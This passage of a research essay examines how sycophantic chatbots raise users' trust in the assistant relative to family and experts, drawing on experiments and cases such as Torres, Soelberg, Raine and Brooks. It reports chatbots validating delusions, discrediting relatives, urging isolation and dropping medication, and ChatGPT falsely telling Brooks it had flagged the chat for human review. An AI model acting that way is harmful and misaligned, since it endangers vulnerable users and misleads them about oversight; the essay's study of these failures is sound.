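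The interviews suggest that users came to trust the chatbot considerably more. Yang and colleagues write that strong validation sometimes made it an "intellectual authority". Participants also reported strained relationships. A marriage could become strained because the chatbot encouraged distrust, or because the husband stopped sleeping and spent the savings. The nine interviews aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

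### How long each influence lasts

The model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to these logs also estimates four influences that an outside source would have to counteract: the effects of the chatbot's delusional messages on the user and on the chatbot's own later messages, and the effects of the user's delusional messages on the chatbot and on the user's own later messages. The half-life in the table is the number of turns after which the effect of a single message has halved. The next column gives the average combined effect of all earlier messages, as the factor by which they multiply the odds that the next message endorses a delusion. The last column gives the number of messages for which a high level of influence tends to persist.

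| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds | Persistence in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.5 | × 3.0 | 17 |
| User on herself | 2.4 | × 1.5 | 10 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 | 9 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 | 4 |

The influence of delusional messages lasts much longer than any half-life because new ones arrive before the effects of the old ones have faded. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the influence of their own earlier messages had multiplied the odds of another delusional message by more than seven.

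A chatbot that keeps its story consistent can dismiss outside evidence without any hostility to the source. If Dana pastes the seismologist's abstract into a conversation in which the chatbot has praised her formula for weeks, the easiest reply reconciles the abstract with that praise, perhaps by suggesting that the test used too few wells. Something similar may have happened to the user who brought the chatbot articles about AI consciousness, though talk of suppression goes well beyond keeping a story consistent.

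The user's influence on herself is, on average, as strong as the chatbot's influence on her, and the effect of each message lasts three times as long. This pattern suggests that she would carry on by herself for a while even if the chatbot stopped responding. The model can't show whether she would listen to her sister in the meantime. It measures time in turns, so a weekend away with her sister counts as no time, and it covers only messages that endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues list the effect of a chatbot's refusals and corrections as a subject for later work.

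### Torres, Soelberg and the lawsuits

Journalists and lawyers have published the most explicit examples of chatbots discouraging users' contact with other people. *They Asked ChatGPT Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (Hill, 2025) describes Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. The chatbot encouraged him to think he could escape the simulation. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to have "minimal interaction" with people, and he cut himself off from friends and family.

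This case mainly involves omission. The chatbot cut him off from people who might have disagreed with him, without calling them liars in the reported exchanges. Its advice about the medication overrode a doctor's without criticizing the doctor. But the theory itself discredits other people to some extent, because someone who thinks the world was built to contain him has reason to suspect everyone in it.

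Torres eventually accused the chatbot of lying. It agreed, said that it had manipulated him and others, and suggested that he expose this to journalists, which he set about doing. He accepted the chatbot's statement that it had deceived him and then believed its new story too, which seems to show very high trust in it. A correction from a friend would have been a useful comparison, but by then he had few friends around.

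In the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, ChatGPT openly discredited his mother. Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut with a history of mental health problems, killed her and himself in August 2025. *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (Jargon and Kessler, 2025) draws on videos of his chats that he had posted online. He suspected his mother of spying on him. When she was angry that he had switched off a printer they shared, ChatGPT suggested that her reaction fitted someone protecting a surveillance device. When he said she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT said it believed him.

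At one point Soelberg asked the chatbot to assess his state of mind, and it told him that his risk of delusion was close to zero. He seems to have wanted an outside opinion, and the chatbot gave its own instead. Such reassurance differs from omitting information or attacking someone's character, but it may do as much harm as either, because a user who thinks he has already had his state of mind checked is less likely to seek an outside opinion.

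Soelberg appears to have suspected his mother before the chatbot agreed with him. A sycophantic assistant can turn users against their families without any policy of doing so, simply by agreeing with "my mother is spying on me" as it would with "my formula predicts earthquakes". If Dana complains that seismologists exclude outsiders, an assistant that agrees with most of what she says will probably agree with that too, giving her a second opinion that confirms her distrust.

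His mother's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The complaint alleges much more than the videos show. It says ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody except itself, and portrayed delivery drivers, police officers and friends as agents working against him. If that is accurate, ChatGPT preempted outside sources as well as discrediting them, because Soelberg would have discounted reassurance from any of these people before hearing it.

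The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege in a complaint that ChatGPT told him his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, while the chatbot had seen everything. In the alleged message, the chatbot claims a unique connection with Raine and lowers his brother's standing by portraying him as uninformed rather than dishonest. OpenAI has responded in court that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and claim to know a user better than his brother does in another.

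Seven more suits followed in November 2025, including one from Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. One of the seven alleges that ChatGPT told a woman her friends and family were not real people, which would be an extreme case of discrediting outside sources. Another alleges that when a man asked about seeing a therapist, the chatbot offered to keep talking with him instead of helping him find one, which would be omission. Plaintiffs' lawyers wrote all of these complaints. They choose the most damaging passages from very long logs, and evidence that a user was isolated from family helps their case.

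In a smaller case, outside criticism reached a user but did not change the user's behaviour. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, describe how one of them spent three days writing elaborate instructions for a language model to help regulate the writer's own thinking. Within 48 hours, this person was handing decisions to the model and answering other people's criticism with text the model had written, without telling them. Two people noticed that something was wrong before they knew the cause, and one of them became the co-author. The behaviour stopped when a third party forced a break.

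The builder passed critics' objections to the model and passed its replies back, and so may never have weighed the objections. Nobody had to discredit the critics. Dana could do the same with her sister's emails and feel that she was engaging with the other side. But this is a single self-reported case, and the builder has bipolar disorder and had gone without sleep while finishing the system. Cheng and Song acknowledge they can't rule out a hypomanic episode.

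### Ordinary conversations

The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues gives some idea of how far these patterns extend beyond the famous cases. The worrying patterns they found include definitive moral judgements about third parties and validation of users' stories of persecution, both of which can discredit outsiders. If a user describes a quarrel with a partner and the assistant, having heard only one side, says the partner is manipulative, the user has a reason to discount whatever the partner says next.

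Sharma and colleagues also found that users treated Claude as an authority to an extreme degree in roughly one conversation in 3,900, about a third as often as they found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality. If distorted beliefs usually came from extreme deference, one might expect that deference to be at least as common. But the two measures have separate thresholds, and both cover one conversation at a time, so the difference only weakly suggests that many distorted beliefs form without extreme deference.

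Most of the third parties in such conversations are probably partners, relatives and colleagues, since the risks were highest where people discussed their relationships and lifestyle. Distrusting a former partner doesn't stop someone from believing a seismologist, so distrust would have to extend to people who know about earthquakes to sustain a belief like Dana's. None of the large studies counts that kind of distrust separately.

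### Who is missing from the logs

The study of the 19 users has no comparison group, since nobody has applied its 28 codes to the logs of people who talked to GPT-4o just as much and came to no harm. A chatbot might claim a unique connection in 7.7% of its messages to any devoted user, and if so, the claim would explain little about delusion. The researchers say their codes describe what happened in these conversations and can't be used to tell a delusional log from an ordinary one.

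The way people entered the collection probably distorts the picture in two directions. Journalists prefer cases in which the chatbot said something outrageous, so cases from the press are likely to contain more explicit attacks on outsiders than usual. Members of the support group, on the other hand, have decided that the chatbot harmed them, and most could do so only after coming to believe somebody else. A user who still thinks that only the chatbot can be trusted has no reason to join such a group or give researchers her logs, so the people most firmly in an echo chamber are the least likely to be counted.

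Logs also show only what people type. If Dana's sister raised the seismologist's paper over dinner and Dana changed the subject, that exchange would not appear in the transcript. Researchers would have to ask Dana whether her trust in other people had fallen.

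## How agreeable chatbots change whom users trust

The gap between Dana's trust in the assistant and her trust in everyone else could widen because she trusts the assistant more or because she trusts seismologists, friends and relatives less. Experimenters can distinguish these by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable chatbot, then asking how much they trust the chatbot and how much they trust other sources. The best-known experiments asked only about the chatbot.

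### More trust in the assistant

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about quarrels. In the first, 804 people read a post from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and imagined that they had written it. Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified for some participants and as unjustified for others.

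The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the agreeable AI than with the disagreeing one.

| Participant's rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
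| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

All of these differences are too large to be due to chance. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that a single interaction made people less willing to repair a conflict.

The trust ratings cover only the assistant. In the second experiment, the comparison chatbot was instructed to find the participant's behaviour unacceptable, so the ratings don't show whether people trusted the agreeable chatbot more than they would trust an ordinary one, or trusted the disapproving one less. The gap was also modest, at about 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and the percentages imply that even the disapproving chatbot scored around 5.

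*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* suggests that much of the difference comes from lost trust in the critic. In its experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.52 points lower than the default on trust and 0.78 points lower on respect. But users did not trust the versions told to flatter significantly more than the default. The default was already agreeable, matching the user's stated opinion in 72% to 80% of cases on tests where a neutral model would match it about half the time. So an assistant may gain little by flattering Dana more than it already does, but lose some of her trust if it stops. But the instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a warmer critic might have lost less trust.

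Users of the agreeable chatbot may have become less willing to repair a relationship because they lacked information about the other person's feelings, rather than because they distrusted that person. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone who never hears why a friend was hurt has less reason to apologise, even if their opinion of the friend hasn't changed.

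The 13% increase in willingness to return could also make a bubble worse. If Dana returns more often to a source that leaves things out, a larger share of what she hears about earthquakes will come from that source, even if her opinion of seismologists doesn't change.

### One-sided facts and apparent bias

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih describes the set-ups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment,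 with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and the researchers divided the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that didn't.

A chatbot instructed to agree with users made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer. A disagreeing chatbot lowered both, reducing extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The conversations were brief, and the changes were small.

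The third experiment helps explain what caused the changes. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This result favours the missing-information view. A chatbot that offers no facts still expresses agreement or disagreement, which should have swayed anyone who treated it as an authority. It seems to have had very little effect on participants. They responded to facts, and those who heard facts from the other side became less extreme, as we would expect of people in an epistemic bubble. If Dana is similar, the assistant's compliments do less to convince her than its list of earthquakes that fit the formula, and a list of the formula's misses could do a lot to change her mind.

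Enjoyment may still matter over a longer period. Even if validation doesn't change people's minds in one conversation, it can bring them back for more, and each conversation gives them more one-sided facts. An experiment with a single short conversation can't detect this.

Rathje and colleagues also asked participants how biased the chatbots seemed, and the answers fit the lost-trust view better. Participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side. If people mistake agreement for neutrality, they will tend to see a neutral critic as an opponent. Dana could then conclude that the seismologist has an agenda only because he is the first person in weeks to tell her she is wrong.

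Cheng and colleagues found less of this. When their participants described the chatbot in their own words, they called it "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether or not it had agreed with them. Politics may explain the difference, since Americans who hear an opposing view on gun control can easily guess which party holds it. Earthquake prediction isn't a partisan issue, but Dana could still sort people into outsiders and the establishment.

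People also seem to take in some of what a critical chatbot tells them, even when they dislike it or think it's biased. The disagreeing chatbot shifted people's attitudes although they considered it highly biased. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people trusted the accuracy-first chatbot less than the default one, but they lost confidence in their opinions after 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the default.

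A warning given in advance seems to do more damage. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about an economic policy question. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation, using only truthful arguments. Beforehand, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Participants warned of this bias were harder to persuade.

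The researchers' warning about the chatbot is close to evidential preemption, with the chatbot as the discredited outsider. Participants in the Rathje experiments got no such warning and had to judge the chatbot's bias for themselves. The experiment with the warning can't show whether a chatbot's warning about people, such as the remark to Dana about closed-minded specialists, would work as well.

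### Users who notice the flattery

A user who realised how agreeable the assistant was could trust it less and so close part of the gap. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that their chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often than those who didn't. Real users don't always notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and half noticed no difference. Another five attributed the difference to things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation. The rest alluded to sycophancy, and one said that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt" and would have preferred a rude chatbot.

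People recognise sycophancy much better when a questionnaire draws their attention to it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But in two studies, trust in the chatbot had almost no correlation with how much uncritical agreement people perceived (−0.01 and 0.02). Trust was lower when people found the chatbot obsequious, or grovelling (−0.26 and −0.34), and higher when they found it excited (0.24 and 0.25).

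These correlations don't establish causation, since people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to call it grovelling. They do suggest that users wrongly watch for flattery rather than uncritical agreement. An assistant that calmly accepted Dana's results and eagerly proposed the next refinement would mislead her just as much as one that called her a genius in every message, but she might keep trusting it after the constant praise had put her off the other.

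*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions among ChatGPT users. Some decided that the chatbot's feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Some of them lost motivation and began to doubt their own work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others welcomed the validation and credited it with improving their mental health.

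Users who had caught ChatGPT flattering them were also unsure which of its replies to believe. Their doubt could make it harder for the assistant to correct them later, even if an update improves it. A careful reasoner would give extra weight to a flatterer's rare criticism, but a disappointed user may discount everything the assistant says.

A warning label is an obvious way to help people notice that a chatbot is sycophantic. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight turns. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a banner adding that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships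 and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its competence by 0.11. People who saw them also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were still about as sure they were in the right and about as reluctant to repair the conflict.

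The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These drops were not statistically significant, but they were close in size to the significant drop of 0.11 in trust in the chatbot's competence. The margins of error include drops of up to 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly. The estimated effects on willingness to repair the conflict were closer to zero, at 0.06 and −0.01.

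Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings failed because flattery works through feelings. The labels didn't make people feel any less understood, validated or cared for. People may also have assumed that the warning applied to others. Another possible reason is that the warnings didn't supply the missing information. Someone who reads that a chatbot may be one-sided still doesn't know how the friend they quarrelled with saw things. Similarly, Dana could accept that her assistant flatters her and still not know how many earthquakes her formula missed.

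A warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party made it less persuasive, while a warning that a chatbot leaned towards the user barely changed its influence. The experiments covered different subjects and measured different outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a trust gap will be harder to close than to create if people generally heed warnings about sources biased against them more than warnings about sources biased in their favour.

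### Less trust in other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how users' trust in outsiders changes. The three-week study assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no assigned chatbot. The neutral version presented several points of view without taking sides. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Each week, they also rated how inclined they were to take such matters to the chatbot and to close friends and family.

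People in the sycophantic group still preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but only slightly. Their preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. This is better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' live experiment on one point, because the comparison chatbot here did not criticise anyone. The shift appeared early and persisted for all three weeks.

A smaller preference for friends and family over the chatbot could mean that participants came to think more of the chatbot, less of friends and family, or both. Most of the evidence suggests that they came to think more of the chatbot. Feeling understood by the chatbot and finding it helpful each statistically accounted for about half of the shift, with some overlap. Increased certainty did not account for it. Participants also reported, before and after the three weeks, how well other people understood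 them. The sycophantic group ended up 0.08 standard deviations below the neutral group, which could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real fall of about 0.2.

Participants in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with people as before. Both groups felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, but by 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap seems to explain much of the difference in satisfaction. It apparently arose because the sycophantic chatbot made participants feel better understood, not because friends and relatives had become worse listeners.

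Even one conversation can discourage people from consulting someone else. In a separate experiment with 592 people, each participant named a partner, friend or relative they would normally ask for advice, then discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected that getting this person to understand would take more effort (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The effects were stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

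All of this could happen while Dana still considers her sister honest and sensible. She might just find it tiring to explain the formula to her, especially after an evening with an assistant that understood at once. Her sister would then have fewer chances to mention the seismologist's paper. Dana would be maintaining her own epistemic bubble because she finds outsiders less appealing, though still as credible as before.

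The researchers also suspected that discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot might lower people's opinion of the other person, which would be closer to discrediting an outside source. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Some of the ChatGPT users in the online discussions feared that constant validation makes people feel justified in cutting off relationships. That may happen over months, or to a few people, but it did not show up in this experiment.

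These effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or high prior trust in AI advice. Unlike Dana's chatbot, this one kept no memory of past conversations. A chatbot with a record of what users had confided over three weeks might have shifted their preferences further.

### How to measure trust in experts

Preferring to take personal problems to a friend is different from trusting a scientist, because people want sympathy from a friend, while Dana needs the seismologist to be competent and honest. The main outcomes in these experiments don't include trust in scientists, doctors or journalists, so those outcomes can't show whether agreeable chatbots erode that trust.

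A modified version of the three-week study could separate the effect of a chatbot's agreement from the effect of its remarks about experts. Participants would discuss a harmless factual question that interests them with one of three assistants. The first would be neutral. The second would agree with them but never comment on experts. The third would agree with them and occasionally remark that specialists resist ideas from outside their field. A fourth group would have no assistant. The researchers would have to correct any false impressions afterwards, and they should probably exclude people at risk of psychosis.

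Asking participants how much they trust experts would give some idea, but people may say they respect scientists and then ignore them. A behavioural measure would be harder to fake. Before and after the three weeks, each participant could estimate some quantity, such as the number of strong earthquakes in a year, then see a specialist's estimate and revise their own. A participant who guessed 100, saw the specialist's estimate of 200 and settled on 150 would have moved halfway. Repeating the test with estimates from a friend, a newspaper and the assistant would measure trust in the assistant and in outside sources in the same units. Some questions should cover unrelated subjects, to show whether any distrust spreads.

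If participants with either agreeable assistant moved further than before towards the assistant's estimates but just as far towards the specialist's, their trust in the assistant would have risen without their trust in the specialist falling. If they moved less towards the specialist's estimates even when the assistant had never mentioned experts, agreement alone would be enough to reduce some of their trust in experts. If only the third group moved less towards the specialist's estimates, that would suggest the assistant's remarks about specialists were the cause.

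The study would need roughly 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is about the size of the effects on social satisfaction and advice-seeking. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 1,570 per group, or more than 6,000 across all four groups. The three-week study had about 340 per group. Collecting repeated estimates from each person would reduce the number of people needed, because it would make the measurement of each person's trust less noisy.

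## Whether outside evidence brings people back

The most direct way to test the two explanations is to give believers good contrary evidence and see whether they change their minds. The evidence should persuade people in an epistemic bubble but mostly fail to persuade those in an echo chamber. The largest experiments of this kind concern conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect on believers, because they thought believers wanted the theories to be true or would treat any rebuttal as part of the plot.

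### Eight minutes with a chatbot

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then spent three rounds arguing against the theory with some participants, responding to their reasons, and chatted with the others about an unrelated topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

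Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of the people who had argued with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the controls. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant drift back towards the old belief.

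That is a large change for eight minutes, though nearly three-quarters of the first treated group still rated their theory at 50 or above. People who called the theory extremely important to them moved less, by about 6 points. People who trusted AI more moved further, as did people who trusted institutions more. An echo chamber would produce the link with trust in institutions, since the chatbot's facts come largely from them. But the effect persisted in every subgroup the researchers examined.

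### Facts, tone or messenger

People might listen to a chatbot because it seems neutral, is patient, or has good answers. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers. The table shows the main versions.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
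| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, without facts, did clearly worse than the standard one. Its messages relied on stories and emotional appeals, such as a request to think of the victims of 9/11. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so tone and framing may still matter a little. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full dialogue and 1.4 for an unrelated chat.

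Knowing in advance that the AI would argue against them did little to protect people's beliefs. But the earlier experiment on political bias found that ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had read that it leaned towards the party they opposed. Evidential preemption may therefore depend on giving people a reason to distrust the critic, as well as warning them to expect criticism.

The second experiment also asked people how many arguments against their theory they had already heard. If they had only been missing the other side, those who had heard the most should have changed their beliefs the least, but prior exposure made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people need the right counterevidence. A believer can know that critics exist without having heard an answer to their own reasons. Dana probably knows that most scientists doubt earthquake prediction, but she may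 never have heard why matching a dozen past earthquakes proves so little.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the messenger had to be an AI. GPT-4o argued with 955 people, some of whom were told it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Neither this label nor a more human tone made a significant difference. The disguise was imperfect, since only 45% of the people in the expert group wrote something that showed they thought they had talked to a human. The experiment also covered beliefs that experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. These beliefs, the category that includes Dana's formula, fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories.

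In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) did find a difference, on theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. It made no difference whether the supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants considered the "human" more neutral than the AI, which seems to explain much of the gap. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have made the human label seem more effective than it was.

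An echo chamber about COVID-19 would discredit people like journalists first. If these participants were in an echo chamber, it did not stop them from listening to someone they believed was a journalist.

### What this shows about distrust

So general distrust can't explain why most of these beliefs persist. Still, belief fell less on average than it would have if people had fully trusted the source. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If we treat these averages as probabilities, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.1, which is what we would expect if people thought the source was right 68% of the time. A source they thought was right 90% of the time would have cut the odds by a factor of nine, and one they thought was guessing would have left them unchanged. However, the average may combine a minority who gave up their theory with a majority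 who discounted almost everything they heard.

The results are also hard to apply to Dana, because conspiracy theories usually accuse governments, companies or the media, and few accuse chatbots. Someone who would reject a report from officials may therefore accept it from a chatbot. Even participants whose trust in AI was well below average moved by 10.7 points. A person could therefore have a wide trust gap and still respond to the evidence in these experiments. Dana sees the AI as the trusted insider, so the equivalent test would be a refutation from the seismologist. The experiments with human labels come closer, but none of the supposed humans said they worked for an organisation that the theory accused.

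Giving up a theory does not always restore trust in the people it accused. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with an unrelated conversation. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points in the Kirk experiment but did not change significantly in the Trump one, perhaps because officials had explained very little yet. If Dana abandoned her formula, she might still think seismologists were closed-minded, which would leave her open to another theory.

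The participants had also not built their beliefs with the chatbot that argued against them, or with any other AI. They signed up for online studies without knowing the subject, so they may not include the most committed believers.

### Beliefs that a chatbot has just created

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling this gap. In the study, 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. People who talked to the chatbot promoting the theory rated its arguments higher than the other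 group rated theirs, and their trust in AI rose more.

In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points but now raised it by only 4.8. When it did raise belief, it did so by presenting suggestive facts without their context, much like the factual sycophant in the simulations.

After the chatbot had argued people towards a conspiracy theory, all of them received a correction. They read that the AI might have misled them, answered questions to show they understood this, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. So people can readily abandon a belief that a chatbot has given them, at least when they have held it for only a few minutes and haven't acted on it. But the correction both supplied the missing facts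 and discredited the first chatbot, so it can't show which of these mattered. Giving some people only the warning and others only the rebuttal would separate the two.

Correcting one belief may not help with the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real over four weeks. While a chatbot was helping them, they were about 21 percentage points more accurate than before. On new items that they judged alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not change significantly, so the drop may not mean that the chatbot damaged their judgement. Tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot could also explain it, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. It is safer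 to conclude that people learned little from a month of corrections about spotting fake news for themselves.

### The backfire effect

Nguyen argues that exposure to outsiders can strengthen an echo chamber. Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the "backfire effect", in which a correction makes people believe the error more firmly. The first study, by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in 2010, found it for only two of five topics, according to The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026). Nyhan later wrote that such effects seem to be "extremely rare in practice".

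Some apparent backfires are probably measurement error. If someone rates a claim at 60 one day and 70 the next for no particular reason, a correction given in between will appear to have backfired. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found more backfiring on questions that measured belief less reliably.

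Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies of science misinformation concluded that debunking had failed on average, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that could have been due to chance. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. The response from the meta-analysis's side, *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), puts the effect of corrections at 0.39 and distinguishes it from a measure of how far misinformation persists. Both effects are in the direction of the truth, so neither is a backfire.

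So Dana's sister need not worry that sending the seismologist's paper will usually make things worse. But an echo chamber gives people a reason to expect lies from whoever corrects them, and most people in these studies had no such reason. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes three experiments with 1,156 people, in which corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week. There was some mixed evidence that they could backfire when people were sceptical of the correction.

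The increase in confidence expected in an echo chamber may also be too small to notice. In the version of the earlier example where Dana thought the seismologist was right only 30% of the time, Dana's confidence rose from 0.95 to 0.98 after he rejected the claim, and a 3-point rise is hard to detect on a rating scale. The backfire research is therefore stronger evidence against large backfire effects than against Nguyen's main claim that exposure alone achieves nothing inside an echo chamber.

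### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who is suing OpenAI, spent three weeks in May 2025 in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT (Hill and Freedman, *The New York Times*, August 2025). It began with his question about the number pi and grew into a supposed new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Adler (2025) later reviewed the transcripts, which exceed a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. By the end, ChatGPT had told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die.

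Brooks had doubts throughout. Hill and Freedman counted more than 50 times when he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and it reassured him each time. It also urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other authorities. He wrote to officials and security specialists, but almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that they were silent because the discovery was so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

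Brooks eventually described the discovery to Google's Gemini, a chatbot he used for work. Gemini said the chance that any of it was true was close to zero, and that language models can produce convincing but false stories. He then confronted ChatGPT, which finally said the discovery wasn't real.

Brooks then told ChatGPT to report to OpenAI what had happened. ChatGPT said it had flagged the conversation for human review, and insisted on this when he questioned it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do so. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

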